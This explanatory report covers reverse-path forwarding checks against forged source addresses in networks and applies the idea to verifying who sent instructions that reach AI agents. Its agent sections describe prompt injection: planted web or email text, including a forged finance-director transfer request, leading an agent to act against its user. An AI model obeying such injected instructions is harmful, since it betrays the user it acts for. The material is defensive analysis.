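# Reverse-path checks and the claimed origin of AI agents' tool calls

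## What a reverse-path check tests, in networks and for AI agents

Unicast reverse path forwarding (uRPF) is a test that internet routers run on arriving packets to catch forged sender addresses. The router looks up the packet's stated sender address, finds which of its own connections leads back to that address, and drops the packet if it arrived on a different one. The test checks only whether the stated address fits the routes the router already holds, so it can't establish who sent the packet. It stops a good deal of forgery but also drops some legitimate traffic.

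AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools on someone's behalf, face a similar problem. They receive messages from owners, strangers, web pages and other agents, and anyone can type the owner's name at the top of a message. Whether the router's test would help agents depends on what the test needs to work, so this section covers networks first.

### A source address is only a claim

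Data crosses the internet in packets, each starting with a header that contains a destination address and a source address. Routers need only the destination address to deliver a packet. The sending computer fills in the source address and can write any address there. McPherson, Baker and Halpern (2013) explain in *Source Address Validation Improvement (SAVI) Threat Scope* that the network keeps no state about the hosts that use it, which is normally a benefit but leaves it unable to detect a false source address. Dehghanchaleshtori, Dalia and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *LIHA*.

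Spoofing means sending a packet, message or request under someone else's identity. On a network, replies go to the forged address, so spoofing is mostly useful when the attacker needs no reply, as in a flood of junk traffic, or when the misdirected reply does the damage. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to a public server with the victim's address in the source field, and the server sends its much larger answers to the victim. McPherson and colleagues cite attacks from early 2006 against the internet's root and top-level domain name servers, with an amplification of about 72 to 1. At that rate, 27 machines with 512 kilobits per second each could direct a gigabit per second at one target.

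### How a router knows the way back

A router has several interfaces, the ports or links on which packets arrive and leave. Its forwarding table lists which interface to use for each destination. Listing every address separately would make the table impractically large, so each entry covers a prefix, a block of addresses that routing treats as one unit. For instance, 203.0.113.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113. When two entries cover the same address, the router follows the one with the smaller block.

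Forwarding-table entries for distant prefixes come from other networks. The internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network under one operator, which exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the procedure. When a neighbour announces a path to a prefix, the router compares it with the paths its other neighbours have announced. If the new path is better, the router puts it in the forwarding table and announces it to its neighbours, with itself as the next step. When a neighbour withdraws the route in use, the router switches to the best remaining one or, if there is none, withdraws its own announcement of the prefix.

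The resulting tables are large. A report of 5 December 2026 on a mailing list of RIPE, the European network operators' forum, listed 1,089,146 entries and 79,972 autonomous systems for IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use. These figures come from one router in Japan, and another router's would differ somewhat because, as APNIC stresses, BGP has no single authoritative table. A router that falls behind on updates can also keep advertising "ghost" routes to prefixes that nobody can reach any more. uRPF relies on the router's own table, which may be out of date.

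### The lookup

uRPF uses the forwarding table backwards. Suppose a packet arrives on interface 2 with 203.0.113.7 in its source field. The router looks up 203.0.113.7 as if it were a destination, and the table returns the interface on which the router would send a packet there. Baker and Savola (2004), in *Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks*, give the rule for the strict form of the test: the packet passes if that interface is the one on which it arrived. If the table returns interface 5, the router drops the packet. (Looser forms accept several interfaces, or any interface at all so long as some route to the source exists.)

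A reverse-path check assumes that routes are symmetric. In the working draft *Problem Statement, Gap Analysis, and Requirements for Inter-Domain Source Address Validation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain that in many cases the best next hop towards an address is also the best previous hop from it. Between large networks, however, the outward and return routes often differ, so a packet with a genuine source address can fail the check. The check is still attractive because it needs little upkeep. An operator could instead write a list of permitted source prefixes for each interface by hand, but Baker and Savola warn that an outdated list blocks legitimate traffic. The forwarding table updates automatically when routes change, and the router needs it anyway.

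Passing a reverse-path check ties a packet to a direction but not to a specific machine. For example, a computer behind interface 2 can use the address of another computer behind interface 2 and still pass. Directionality is the term for how closely a check ties a source to the particular interface or channel by which it should arrive. It tends to weaken with distance from the sender. McPherson and colleagues point out that a switch connected directly to the sender's cable can match an address to a port, while routers further along can confirm only that a prefix belongs somewhere in that direction.

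In the broad sense, a reverse-path check is any test that compares how a message arrived with how one would reach its claimed sender. It is useful only if the way the message arrived is harder to fake than the sender's name. This principle applies beyond routes. Under a framework from the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, local networks bind each address to a property of the host's network attachment that must be harder to spoof than the address.

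### Lookup, challenge and signature

uRPF is passive. The router sends nothing and waits for nothing, and the supposed sender never learns that a check took place. Other tests of a claimed sender do more work and prove something different.

An active challenge tests a claimed address by sending a secret to it and waiting for the secret to come back. Tschofenig, Kraus and Fossati, in *Return Routability Check for DTLS 1.2 and 1.3*, specify one for DTLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic between two machines. Suppose a client has been exchanging data with a server from address A, and a packet on the same connection then arrives from address B. The client may have changed networks, or an attacker may have rewritten the source field so that the server's replies will hit a victim at B. The server stops sending application data, or caps it at three times the amount it has received from B, and sends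 B a short message containing an unpredictable 64-bit number. If the number comes back before a timer runs out (one second if the server has no better estimate), the server adopts B as the client's address; otherwise it keeps A.

The message is encrypted, so a victim at B who lacks the connection's keys cannot answer it. In this protocol, the echo therefore shows possession of the keys as well as reachability. The check does not stop an attacker on the path between the two machines, who can redirect the challenge to the real client.

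A signature proves that the sender holds a key, even if the sender can't be reached. Strictly, a digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to verify. When both sides share a single secret, the result is a message authentication code, which serves the same purpose here. Dehghanchaleshtori and colleagues built a system that uses these codes, with a secret key for each source prefix. The sender hashes chosen header fields with the key and puts the result in the packet. A verifier that holds the key repeats the computation and drops the packet if the results don't match.

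They say that routing filters such as uRPF check whether a source is plausible, while their system checks whether the packet carries a valid code for that source prefix. Their system ignores the direction a packet comes from, which avoids the problem with asymmetric routes but also lets an eavesdropper copy a valid packet and resend it from elsewhere until the key changes. It also requires someone to distribute the keys, whereas uRPF uses a table that already exists.

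### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent works on a user's task in a loop. Its language model proposes a tool call, which is a request for a program to do something, such as send an email or run a command. The program returns its output, which the model reads before proposing the next call. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates calls that only read from calls that change something outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, and focuses its defence on the second kind.

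A model receives its user's instructions and the material that tools return in the same stretch of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that the agent reads, so that the agent acts on it against its user's wishes. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), a browser security specialist describes the danger as an agent mistaking web content for instructions from its user. Ma and colleagues measured a 49.6% success rate for such attacks on one benchmark against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The problem remains, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) still lists defence against prompt injection among developers' ongoing work.

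Injected text involves spoofing when it also misstates who wrote it. A message's claimed origin is the person, agent or system it gives as its source. Ma and colleagues give the example of a phishing email whose body and display name identify the sender as the user's bank. The attacker writes both, just as a host writes its own source address, but does not control the authenticated sender identity if the mail system authenticates senders properly. A channel is an authenticated account, session or connection through which a message reaches an agent.

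A reverse-path check for agents would also need a channel record, a stored list of the channels each originator may use to reach the agent. Suppose a payments agent's record lists only one chat account for the company's finance director. Someone emails the agent from an outside address, signs with the director's name and requests a transfer. A program outside the model looks up the director's record, finds that the email address doesn't match the chat account, and blocks the tool call. The check runs without contacting the director and needs no keys beyond those that already protect the accounts.

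Tool calls also have claimed origins. According to the IETF draft *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), an agent calls a tool with credentials that belong to a human account, so the server behind the tool cannot tell whether a person or an agent is acting.

### The correspondences

Searches of the web and preprints turned up no published proposal that applies uRPF to agents. The comparison is this report's own analogy, not an established protocol, and its usefulness has to be shown in each case.

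The closest borrowing from routing is Michalak's (2026) *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, which adapts route origin authorization rather than the reverse-path check. In routing, a route origin authorization is a signed statement of which autonomous system may announce which prefix. In AgentROA, the organisation that deploys an agent signs a list of the capabilities the agent may use, and a gateway outside the agent's process checks each tool call against that list. This tests a signature and permissions, but does not compare the channel by which an instruction reached the agent with the channel expected of its author. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies ordinary network filtering to agents, for example by listing the domains a browsing tool may visit or the accounts a messaging skill may contact. Those lists restrict where an agent's traffic may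 go, but do not verify who sent an instruction.

The table sets out the analogy. Later cases strain all four rows, the third most of all.

| In a network | For an agent | Where later cases strain the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Claimed origin | A packet has one source field in a fixed place. Text can carry several claims of origin, or none, anywhere in it. |
| Interface | Channel | A router always has the arrival interface to hand. A forwarded message or a delegated task arrives by the intermediary's channel. |
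| Forwarding table | Channel record | Routers need their table to deliver traffic at all. Someone has to write a channel record and keep it current for the sake of the check. |
| Dropped packet | Refused tool call | A router discards the suspect packet on arrival. By the time of a tool call, the model has already read the suspect text along with everything else. |

It is also hard to identify what caused a tool call, which the last row doesn't show. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) splits the check on an agent's instructions into which inputs caused an action and where those inputs came from. A router doesn't have to identify a cause, because the packet it tests carries the source address. A tool call has no equivalent field, and it may result from the user's request, a document the agent retrieved and a note in its memory all at once.

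Determining cause requires provenance, the record of where an instruction or piece of data came from and what it passed through. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that keep such records and caution that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. They also found few reports of records protected against tampering. This is a serious gap for a reverse-path check, because an attacker who can edit the record can make any message pass.

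### Improper blocks and improper permits

A check makes an improper block when it rejects a message whose claimed source is true, and an improper permit when it accepts one whose claimed source is false. Li and colleagues use these terms for packets and attribute both errors to an inaccurate table. They also describe a tradeoff in which a method that relaxes directionality to block fewer genuine packets becomes more likely to accept forged ones.

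Agents can make both errors. If the finance director writes from a new account that nobody has entered in the channel record and the agent refuses the request, that is an improper block. If a thief writes from the director's unlocked phone and the payment goes through, that is an improper permit. In the second case, the record is accurate, but someone other than the director is using the channel.

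A harmful message that is honest about its origin falls under neither heading. An attacker can flood a target from a true source address, and uRPF will correctly pass every packet. Likewise, an attacker can publish a web page that instructs an agent to send the user's files to a stranger without disguising who wrote it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement, whose origin is certain but which the user never asked for. So a reverse-path check can catch prompt injection only where the injected text passes under a false origin. It can't determine what a correctly identified source has the authority to ask the agent to do.

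## A customer with one connection: where the check stops forged packets

A reverse-path check works best on the link between an internet provider and a customer that has no other connection. All traffic to and from the customer crosses that link, so the provider's router can identify which source addresses belong there. Filtering at this point has been recommended to network operators since 2000, but many still don't do it, largely because the filter protects other people's networks more than their own.

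### What attackers gain from a forged address

Reflection attacks rely on servers that answer a query without confirming who sent it. Most queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, travel over the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which doesn't have the two sides confirm each other's addresses before they exchange data. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, measures the attacker's gain as the payload bytes in the answer divided by the payload bytes in the query. It lists factors of 28 to 54 for DNS, about 557 for NTP (the protocol that sets computers' clocks) and 10,000 to 51,000 for the caching program memcached.

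*Forward to Hell?* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an amplification factor of 40 as its lower bound for DNS. Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 queries a second, or 48 megabits per second, each with 60 bytes of payload and the victim's address in the source field. Each query triggers a 2,400-byte answer, so the victim receives 1.92 gigabits per second. Counting packet headers, which the factor leaves out, lowers the ratio to about 28. If the attacker spreads the queries over 1,000 servers, each server handles only 100 a second and sends less than 2 megabits per second, which its operator may never notice.

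Koch and colleagues put the number of devices that answer DNS queries from anyone at about 1.7 million in 2024, down from more than 25 million in 2014. That is still plenty for attackers, since most attacks use between 10 and 1,000 of them. But the attacker also needs a provider that lets forged packets out, because with a true source address all 1.92 gigabits would come back to the attacker.

Forged addresses also hide the attacker. A web browser usually opens a connection to a server with a short message called a SYN. The server replies, sets memory aside and waits for a third message to complete the connection. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) describes a flood in which the attacker sends one SYN after another, each with a new made-up source address. The server's replies go to unreachable addresses, the third message never comes, and the waiting connections use up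 the server's resources. The victim's logs contain only random addresses, so they don't help find or block the attacker.

Sometimes the attacker uses a real organisation's address to get that organisation blocked. Ferguson and Senie warned that an administrator who filters out the apparent attacker will cut off innocent users and so complete the attack. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) reports that this happened in April 2019. Someone ran suspicious scans using the addresses of large US banks' websites, the addresses were added to blocklists, and people whose security products relied on those lists couldn't reach their banks.

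Reflection remains common, though estimates of its share of attacks vary. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such floods, reports that DNS amplification rose 215% in the third quarter of 2026 to 3.43% of network-layer attacks. That is roughly 620,000 attacks in three months, based on the total of 18.2 million in The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The security firm Netscout separates reflection from direct-path attacks, which go straight to the target. Pogorelec's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that direct-path attacks made up 64.4% of those Netscout observed in the first half of 2026, and that their share had grown for three half-years in a row. Source filtering can't stop direct-path attacks that come from true addresses. But some direct-path attacks,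 such as SYN floods with random sources, use forged addresses, so filtering would miss less than the full 64.4%.

### The recommendation of 2000

In the IETF's RFC 2827, Ferguson and Senie ask providers to filter a customer's traffic where it enters the provider's network. In their example, the attacker is in a customer network with the prefix 204.69.207.0/24. The provider's router forwards packets from that link only if their source address is within the prefix. The router should also log the packets it drops so that the operator can look into suspicious activity.

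Where a router runs the check matters as much as the rule it applies. On the customer's own link, the router receives the traffic before it mixes with anyone else's, and one short prefix list covers every legitimate source address. A few networks further on, packets from thousands of customers arrive over the same link, and a forged address may look like one of theirs.

The filter lets floods from valid addresses through, but it makes them easier to trace because the attacker has to use an address from the source network's prefix, which identifies that network.

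Ferguson and Senie also considered having routers look up the return path to each source, which is what uRPF does, but decided against it because too many routes on the internet were asymmetric. Four years later, Baker and Savola agreed that the lookup fails between large providers, but called strict uRPF "a very reasonable approach" in front of an edge network, where traffic in both directions commonly takes the same link.

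### One honest packet and one forged packet

Suppose a provider's router has a customer on interface 2 and the rest of the internet on interface 5. Its forwarding table needs only two entries:

| Prefix | Interface |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 (the customer) | 2 |
| 0.0.0.0/0 (every address without a more specific entry) | 5 |

A computer in the customer's network has the address 203.0.113.7 and sends an ordinary query to a DNS server at 198.51.100.53. The packet reaches the router on interface 2. The router first looks up the source, 203.0.113.7. Both entries cover it, so the router uses the one for the smaller block, which gives interface 2. The packet arrived on that interface, so it passes the check. The router then looks up the destination, gets interface 5, and forwards the packet there.

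Now the same computer joins a reflection attack. It sends another query to the same server, but writes the victim's address, 192.0.2.50, in the source field. The router looks up 192.0.2.50. Only the second entry covers it, so the table returns interface 5. But the packet arrived on interface 2, so the router drops it. The DNS server never receives the query, so it sends the victim nothing. The router doesn't have to detect the attack or identify the victim.

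The operator can turn on the same check for interface 5, but it will be much less effective there than on the customer's side. The router will drop any packet from the internet that has one of the customer's addresses as its source, because the table returns interface 2 for those addresses. Any other forged source address will pass, because the table returns interface 5 for every address outside the customer's network.

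### Borrowing a neighbour's address

Even on interface 2, a forged packet passes if it carries a neighbour's address. If the computer at 203.0.113.7 writes 203.0.113.9 in the source field, the router forwards the packet. This improper permit lets the attacker aim a reflection attack at the computer at 203.0.113.9 or make that computer look like the source of a flood.

The check limits the damage because the attacker can impersonate only the 255 other addresses in the block. Ferguson and Senie point out that the network's administrator can also be sure the attack comes from inside the prefix and, at worst, can block the whole range until someone finds the culprit.

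The number of neighbours an attacker can impersonate depends on the size of the address block that the filter treats as one unit. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the filters it measured on outgoing IPv4 traffic worked on blocks between /24 (256 addresses) and /16 (65,536 addresses). A filter can be much finer if it sits next to the sender. When a single computer dials in to a provider, its only valid source is the address that the provider has just assigned to it, and Ferguson and Senie suggested that access servers check for that address. Among IPv6 clients behind some kind of filter, Luckie and colleagues found that about 9% could use only their one assigned address. Another 70% could forge addresses only within their own /64, the block that a household typically gets.

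### What the check depends on here

The customer has only one link, so its genuine packets and the provider's packets to it must both use that link, which makes the routes symmetric. An attacker can put any address in the source field but can't change the provider's forwarding table, which the check relies on. If the customer announces its own prefixes through BGP, the provider has to restrict which announcements it accepts, because a false route would let a forged packet pass the check.

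The table also has to be complete. If a customer uses a prefix without telling its provider, the check will drop traffic from that prefix. The customer has a good reason to tell the provider, though, because without a route it wouldn't receive replies either.

Luckie and colleagues estimated from BGP data that 38.2% of all autonomous systems in August 2019 had no customer networks and bought transit from a single provider. Some had several physical links to that provider, which can cause the strict check to drop legitimate packets, so the study counted them as candidates for a looser form that accepts any interface over which the router has heard a route to the source. The provider can turn this form on without losing legitimate packets if the customer announces all its prefixes on every link. Yet among 438 such networks with test results, 21.5% still let forged packets out from at least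 one prefix, compared with 25.2% of all the networks tested over IPv4. Technical risk can't be the main obstacle if operators skip the check almost as often where it is safe.

### How many networks filter

Outbound filtering stops forged packets from leaving a network, while inbound filtering blocks packets that arrive from outside with a source address inside it. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues combined several measurement methods and sorted autonomous systems by whether the tests found filtering always, sometimes or never.

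| Traffic | Networks measured | No filtering found | Mixed results | Filtering in every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound, IPv4 | 38,039 | 66.6% | 29.6% | 3.9% |
| Inbound, IPv6 | 8,059 | 80.5% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Outbound, IPv4 | 2,648 | 85.8% | 3.2% | 11.0% |
| Outbound, IPv6 | 481 | 12.9% | 6.7% | 80.5% |

Most of the measured gap between outbound filtering of IPv6 and IPv4 probably comes from the test methods, since operators are unlikely to filter IPv6 so much better. A test of outbound filtering requires sending a forged packet from inside the network. In the Spoofer project, run by the research group CAIDA, volunteers install a program that does this. Volunteers tend to care about security, so their networks may filter more than most. Many also sit behind a home router that performs network address translation (NAT), replacing the source address of each outgoing packet with its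 own. Such a router can block or rewrite a forged packet before it reaches any filter. Spoofer covered more than 2,000 autonomous systems in 2024, but only about half of them were tested from a public address.

Researchers can test IPv4 networks without volunteers. One method sends DNS queries into a network to look for a faulty proxy, a device that forwards the query to a DNS server elsewhere without changing the source address. The forwarded packet therefore leaves the network with an outside address on it. If that server's answer comes back, no filter stopped the packet. If no answer comes back, either a filter worked or the network has no such proxy, so the method can't confirm that a network filters. A newer method uses a wider class of misconfigured NAT devices and follows each packet hop by hop, so it can also locate filters. It still reaches only networks that contain a misconfigured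 device, which are probably not the best-run networks.

By contrast, the only data on outgoing IPv6 come from the volunteers. The 85.8% figure comes from a sample with too many careless networks and the 12.9% figure from one with too many careful ones, so neither is a fair estimate for the whole internet. The outbound IPv4 sample is also small, covering about 3% of the roughly 80,000 autonomous systems in the routing table.

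The inbound figures rest on far more networks, because a tester can send the forged packet from outside and look for signs that it got in. Each way of looking has its own slant:

- Volunteers' clients can report the packet directly, but not from behind NAT.
- A DNS server in the target network may act on a forged query and contact a server that the testers control. If it doesn't, the testers send an honest query to confirm that it exists. A server that ignores outsiders will not answer that one, so the method can recognise a filter only in front of servers open to everyone, while it can detect a missing filter in front of either kind. This tilts the count towards "no filtering".
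- IPv6 devices limit how many error messages they send, and forged probes that get in use up part of the allowance. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) cautions that a filter on some router along the way can make an unfiltered network look filtered.
- Some servers number their packets from a single running counter, which jumps if forged packets arrive. Others will switch to smaller packets if a forged message tells them to. Both tests cover only networks that have a suitable server.

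Counting by network also understates the filtering done by a few large providers. Only 3.9% of IPv4 networks filtered inbound traffic in every test, but 24.4% of the measured IPv4 prefixes did. Chunghwa Telecom, SK Broadband and Korea Telecom each filtered inbound traffic for more than 90% of their prefixes.

Operators that filter outgoing IPv4 traffic usually do so close to the sender, as Ferguson and Senie recommended. Wang and colleagues found that, of the filters they could locate, 87.55% were at the first hop and another 8.73% were at the second.

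Luckie and colleagues found that 25.2% of the IPv4 networks Spoofer tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out from at least one prefix. That study relied on volunteers alone, so the jump from there to 85.8% doesn't mean that operators switched their filters off. The IPv6 comparison is fairer, because both outbound figures come from volunteers' clients. In 2019, 32.1% of IPv6 networks had at least one unfiltered prefix, and in January 2026 about 19.5% had missing or inconsistent filtering. That suggests some progress, though the volunteers and the networks they tested have changed. There was little progress before 2019. Among IPv4 clients without NAT, the share of networks that let forged packets out rose from 20.4% in a week of tests in May 2006 to 30.5% in the year to August 2019, while the share of prefixes fell from 18.3% to 14.9%.

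### Who pays and who benefits

A provider that filters outgoing packets has to configure and maintain the filters and handle complaints when something breaks. This protects strangers who would otherwise have received the forged traffic, but the provider remains just as exposed to forged packets from everyone else. Luckie and colleagues call missing filters a negative externality, the economist's term for a harm that falls on people outside the decision. An attacker can also get around one network's filters by moving to a network that has none.

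Inbound filtering protects the network that installs it. Computers often trust addresses from inside their own network more than outside ones, and Baker and Savola warn that an attacker who forges an inside address may get around the access rules on a provider's own routers. Even so, Luckie and colleagues found inbound filtering rarer than outbound, with 67.0% of tested IPv4 networks lacking it for at least one prefix, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. They also cite a 2017 survey of 84 operators, in which respondents reported lacking the time and knowledge to maintain filters, and note that some equipment comes with filtering turned off. Some providers don't filter because a customer might already have a second provider or get one later.

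Attempts to change the incentives have had modest results. The Spoofer team sent 1,877 private warnings to networks between 2016 and 2018 and saw no measurable effect on outbound filtering. After it began posting monthly lists of unfiltered networks to operators' public mailing lists in April 2018, fixes rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Public lists seem to work better than private warnings, but the team still found more than twelve times as many unfixed address blocks as fixed ones. The US National Science Foundation encouraged applicants for campus network grants to address spoofing, with no visible effect.

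CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists 26 networks in the United States and Canada that let forged packets out that month. It also lists six apparent fixes. The project first received forged packets from one of the 26, the large carrier Level 3, in March 2016. Another, ColoCrossing, is on both lists because it had apparently fixed the problem by 19 March, but a forged packet got out the next day. An operator can easily fix one part of a network and miss another, which is one reason Luckie and colleagues want manufacturers to turn filtering on by default.

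### Where a check for agents should sit

For an agent, the closest equivalent to the customer's link is the point where a message arrives through an account or session that belongs to one person, before any software forwards it, summarises it or merges it with other text. A program at that point can compare the account the message used with its claimed origin. A program further in would be in the position of a distant router, because everyone's messages would reach it by the same path. The operator would have to keep the channel record where neither the agent nor the people writing to it can change it, and give each person a separate account, since people who share an inbox could sign as one another. Operators seem to have more incentive to run this check than networks have to filter outbound traffic, because checking incoming instructions protects their own agent. But most of the networks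 measured don't filter inbound traffic either, even though doing so would protect them in a similar way, so an agent platform would do well to have the check on from the start.

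## A customer with two providers: legitimate traffic from an unexpected direction

The customer in the previous case had one link, so its packets left by the same route that replies took back. Many networks buy access from two or more providers, which engineers call multihoming. A multihomed customer may send a packet through one provider while replies to the packet's source address return through the other. Strict uRPF can drop such a packet even though its source address is genuine. Engineers have designed looser versions of the check to avoid this error, but most also accept some forged packets that the strict version would drop.

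### An honest packet on the unexpected link

*Enhanced Feasible-Path Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding* (Sriram, Montgomery and Haas, 2020), which the IETF published as RFC 8704, gives the standard example. Network C has two prefixes, P1 and P2, and two providers, X and Y. It announces P1 only to X and P2 only to Y. X and Y are peers, meaning that they exchange traffic for their customers but neither sells the other access to the rest of the internet. Each announces to the other the prefix it received from C, so X's forwarding table contains these entries:

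| Prefix | Interface |
|---|---|
| P1 | Link to C |
| P2 | Link to Y |

C now sends X a packet with a source address in P2. X looks up the source address in its table and finds the link to Y. The packet arrived on the link to C, so strict uRPF drops it. X's table is accurate, but it records only where X should send traffic for P2, and C is free to send traffic from P2 by another route.

The same thing can happen on the link between the two providers. If C sends a packet from P1 through Y, and Y passes it on to X, X's table returns the link to C. The packet arrived on the link to Y, so X drops it if it runs the strict check on that link.

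C's routers pick an outgoing link by destination, so a packet's source address normally doesn't affect which provider gets it. Incoming traffic is harder to control because other networks choose its path, and C can influence them only through its announcements. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (2017) describes announcing different prefixes to different providers as a common way to steer incoming traffic. The prefixes often overlap. For example, a network may announce a block of 65,536 addresses through one provider and a block of 256 addresses within it through the other. Routers prefer the smaller block, so traffic for those 256 addresses comes in through the second provider.

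*EZ-SAVE* (Scaglione, Furuness and colleagues, 2026) surveyed network operators about these practices. Of the 31 who replied, 30% announced some prefixes to only some of their providers, and just 17% did nothing to steer traffic.

### Accepting any route received on the link

A BGP router stores the routes each neighbour has announced, including those it doesn't use because it has a better one. Feasible-path uRPF accepts a packet if the router has received a route to the packet's source address on the interface where the packet arrived, even if that isn't the best route.

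This helps if C announces both prefixes to both providers. C can still steer its incoming traffic by prepending, or repeating its own AS number in an announcement to make the path look longer. If it announces P2 to X with its number written three times, most networks will prefer the shorter path through Y, so traffic for P2 will keep coming in that way. But X now has a route to P2 on the link to C, so C's packet passes the check. C could also announce to both providers one larger block that covers both prefixes, and announce the smaller blocks separately.

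Feasible-path uRPF doesn't help in the original example, because X never received P2 from C. Baker and Savola warn that any filter on an announcement will in effect filter the packets too.

A feasible-path check can fail even when C announces all its prefixes to both providers. Suppose C announces P1 to Y with C's AS number repeated three times in the path. Y also receives P1 from X, with a two-step path through X and then C. If Y prefers the shorter path, its best route to P1 goes through X, so it doesn't announce P1 to X. If C then sends a packet from P1 through Y to X, the packet arrives on a link where X has received no route to P1, and a feasible-path check on that link drops it.

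C can avoid the problem by having its routers send each outgoing packet to the provider that expects its source address. Packets from P1 would go to X, and packets from P2 would go to Y. Strict uRPF would then work, but C could no longer use whichever provider was faster for a given destination, or simply switch to the other provider when a link failed. Baker and Savola suggest covering link failures with a second connection to each provider or a tunnel.

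### Loose uRPF checks only that a route exists

Loose uRPF passes a packet if the forwarding table contains any route to its source address, whichever interface that route uses. X has a route to P2, so C's packet passes. But if C forged the source address of a bank on another continent, that packet would pass too.

Loose uRPF doesn't check the arrival interface, so it has almost no directionality. Baker and Savola call the name a misnomer and describe the method as a "route presence check". It drops packets whose source address is in a reserved block, such as 10.0.0.0/8 for private networks, or in a block that nobody currently announces. An attacker can't use those addresses for a reflection attack anyway, because the server's answers have to reach the victim. Loose uRPF can reduce a flood of packets with random source addresses, since some of those addresses will have no route.

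A default route can remove even this protection. The two-entry table in the previous case had one, 0.0.0.0/0. It matches every address, so loose uRPF on that router would pass every packet. Some routers avoid this by accepting a match on the default route only for packets that arrive on the interface it points to.

Another variant, loose uRPF ignoring default routes, passes a packet only if the table has a non-default route to its source address. On the same two-entry table, this rule would drop all traffic from the rest of the internet, because only the customer's prefix has its own entry. It therefore suits routers that hold a full or nearly full list of the internet's prefixes.

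Baker and Savola advise against loose uRPF between a provider and an edge network. They consider it more useful on links from an upstream provider, where it can discard packets with unrouted source addresses. It can also show that a neighbour is not filtering its own traffic as promised, but only if the forged addresses happen to be unrouted.

### Grouping prefixes by owner

Enhanced feasible-path uRPF also uses the origin of each BGP route, which is the autonomous system at the far end of the path that first announced the prefix. Under Sriram and colleagues' principle, a router that receives routes for several prefixes with the same origin on different interfaces should accept source addresses from any of those prefixes on any of those interfaces. In the original example, X receives P1 from C and P2 from Y, both with C as their origin, so X accepts packets from P2 on the link to C.

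In this example the looser rule doesn't weaken the check, because C is the only network behind that link and P2 belongs to C. Similarly, an agent's channel record could group the accounts of an owner who writes from several.

RFC 8704 turns the principle into two algorithms, and a slightly larger network shows how they differ. Suppose provider T runs the check. Its customers are M and N, which are small providers themselves, and D, which also has another provider elsewhere. T has one peer, L. Network C buys access from M, N and L, and announces P1 to M, P2 to N and P3 to L. M, N, D and L also announce one prefix each. (C's part of this network follows an example in RFC 8704, with D added.) T receives these routes:

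| Interface | Neighbour | Prefixes received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M (customer) | PM with origin M; P1 with origin C |
| 2 | N (customer) | PN with origin N; P2 with origin C |
| 3 | D (customer) | PD with origin D |
| 4 | L (peer) | PL with origin L; P3 with origin C |

Feasible-path uRPF would accept only the prefixes in each row, so T would drop a packet from P2 that C sent through M. Algorithm A builds a longer list for each customer interface:

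1. List every origin that appears on a customer interface. These are M, N, D and C. L isn't on the list because it appears only on the peer interface.
2. Take one origin and collect all its prefixes from every interface, including those to peers and upstream providers. For C, the set is P1, P2 and P3.
3. Add the whole set to each customer interface that has received at least one prefix in it. For C, these are interfaces 1 and 2.
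4. Do the same for the other origins. This adds PM to interface 1, PN to interface 2 and PD to interface 3.

T ends up with these lists:

| Interface | Source prefixes that Algorithm A accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | PM, P1, P2, P3 |
| 2 | PN, P1, P2, P3 |
| 3 | PD |

C can now send packets from any of its prefixes through either M or N, and T will accept them. Interface 3 still accepts only D's own prefix, so D can't use C's addresses.

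### When a route stops at the next network

Algorithm A works only if at least one of C's routes reaches T through each customer that carries C's packets, and C may have a good reason to prevent that. Suppose C wants M's own customers to reach it directly through M, and everyone else's traffic to come in through N. In BGP, a network can attach tags called communities to its announcements. The NO_EXPORT tag means that the neighbour should use a route without announcing it to other networks. Most routing software follows the tag by default, according to *Global BGP Attacks that Evade Route Monitoring* (2024).

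C now announces P1 and P2 to both M and N, with NO_EXPORT on the announcements to M. M still delivers traffic to C and carries C's outgoing packets. But M no longer announces P1 to T, so T receives different routes:

| Interface | Neighbour | Prefixes received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M (customer) | PM with origin M |
| 2 | N (customer) | PN with origin N; P1 and P2 with origin C |
| 3 | D (customer) | PD with origin D |
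| 4 | L (peer) | PL with origin L; P3 with origin C |

Under Algorithm A, T adds C's prefixes only to interface 2. The list for interface 1 shrinks to PM, and T drops every packet that C sends through M. Strict and feasible-path uRPF drop them as well. C can't solve this by arranging an exception with M alone, because its packets have to pass every check along the path. As Baker and Savola point out, an exception that a customer negotiates with its provider also has to apply at the next provider up.

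In Scaglione and colleagues' survey, 40% of operators said they announced nothing to at least one of their providers, or tagged everything they announced to it with NO_EXPORT. The team found this in only 2.3% of the multihomed edge networks it examined in public routing data. The survey was small, and operators who steer their traffic may have been more likely to answer it. But the public data surely miss many cases, because they come from collectors that routers treat as outside networks. As *Global BGP Attacks that Evade Route Monitoring* explains, a router that receives a route with NO_EXPORT doesn't pass it to a collector. For the same reason, a provider higher up can't easily tell whether any of its customers' customers use the tag.

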